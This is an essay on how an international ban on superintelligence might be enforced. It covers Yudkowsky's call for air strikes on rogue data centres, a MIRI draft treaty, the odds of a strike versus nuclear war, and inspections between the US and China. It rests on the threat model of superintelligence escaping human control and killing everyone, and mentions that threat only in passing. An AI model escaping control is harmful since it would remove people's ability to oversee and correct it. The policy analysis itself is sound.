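In a March 2023 essay for Time, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to large training runs, enforced if necessary by air strikes on any data centre that broke it. He thought governments should fear a war between countries less than a violation of the halt. He also wanted them to stop treating the matter as a conflict between national interests, because he believed superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever built it.

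The MIRI draft is more cautious. It begins with diplomacy and sanctions, has a procedure for settling disputes, and only then lets countries use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt a project. But it presumes that anyone who trains AI beyond the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. It also compares the danger of a country outside the treaty building superintelligence to that of a large-scale nuclear war.

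Whether bombing would make the world safer depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose that a forbidden project has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that an air strike has an 80% chance of stopping it. If a nuclear war would be as bad as that catastrophe, the strike reduces the total danger only if its chance of starting one is below about 8%. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's pessimism and puts the danger from the project at 90% would accept up to an 88% chance of nuclear war. If the government that owns the data centre puts the danger at 1%, it will see the strike as unprovoked aggression and may retaliate.

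Enforcing a ban on superintelligence has a lot in common with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, but a treaty would reduce two of that doctrine's problems. First, a numerical limit in a signed text is a much clearer red line than a judgment about how far a rival's research has got. Second, the states enforcing the ban would also have stopped their own projects, so their target would have less reason to fear that they wanted to dominate it, which is the fear that drives preventive war. But a state that still believed the others were cheating would be as afraid as before.

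The danger of war also depends on the target. The coalition could probably bomb a data centre in a small country without nuclear weapons or powerful allies, though the attack would kill some people and cause much anger. Using force against a country that can hit back is much harder. The United States considered attacking North Korea's nuclear plants in 1994 but did not, partly because North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul. A strike on China or the United States would be far more dangerous. The threat of force is therefore credible mainly against the countries least able to build superintelligence.

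Enforcement also depends on accurate intelligence. False reports about forbidden weapons contributed to the invasion of Iraq and nearly led to the boarding of the Chinese ship. A coalition hunting for smuggled chips would receive many false reports too. AI chips are smaller than parts for a nuclear programme and have far more innocent uses, so inspectors would often have to decide whether a ship or warehouse was worth a confrontation. Their mistakes would be less dangerous if the two governments already had a working channel for discussing them.

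A ban between the United States and China would therefore have to rely mainly on both governments wanting it. If leaders in both countries thought that superintelligence would escape control, they would expect cheating to endanger their own country too, and modest inspections might be enough. But if either government thought that it could control superintelligence and use it to win, it might cheat even with a small chance of getting away with it. Politicians who say that whoever wins AI wins everything give both governments a reason to break the ban.

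Scher and colleagues say that as of mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to sign. They propose starting with openness and confidence-building measures, and adding limits as political support grows. The incident channel and the exchange of testing methods could be a start. Next, both countries could declare their largest data centres, which foreign intelligence agencies probably know about already. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at a summit in Florida in December 2026. Trump had said he was open to "reasonable" rules for AI, but not if they would destroy "trillions of dollars of value".
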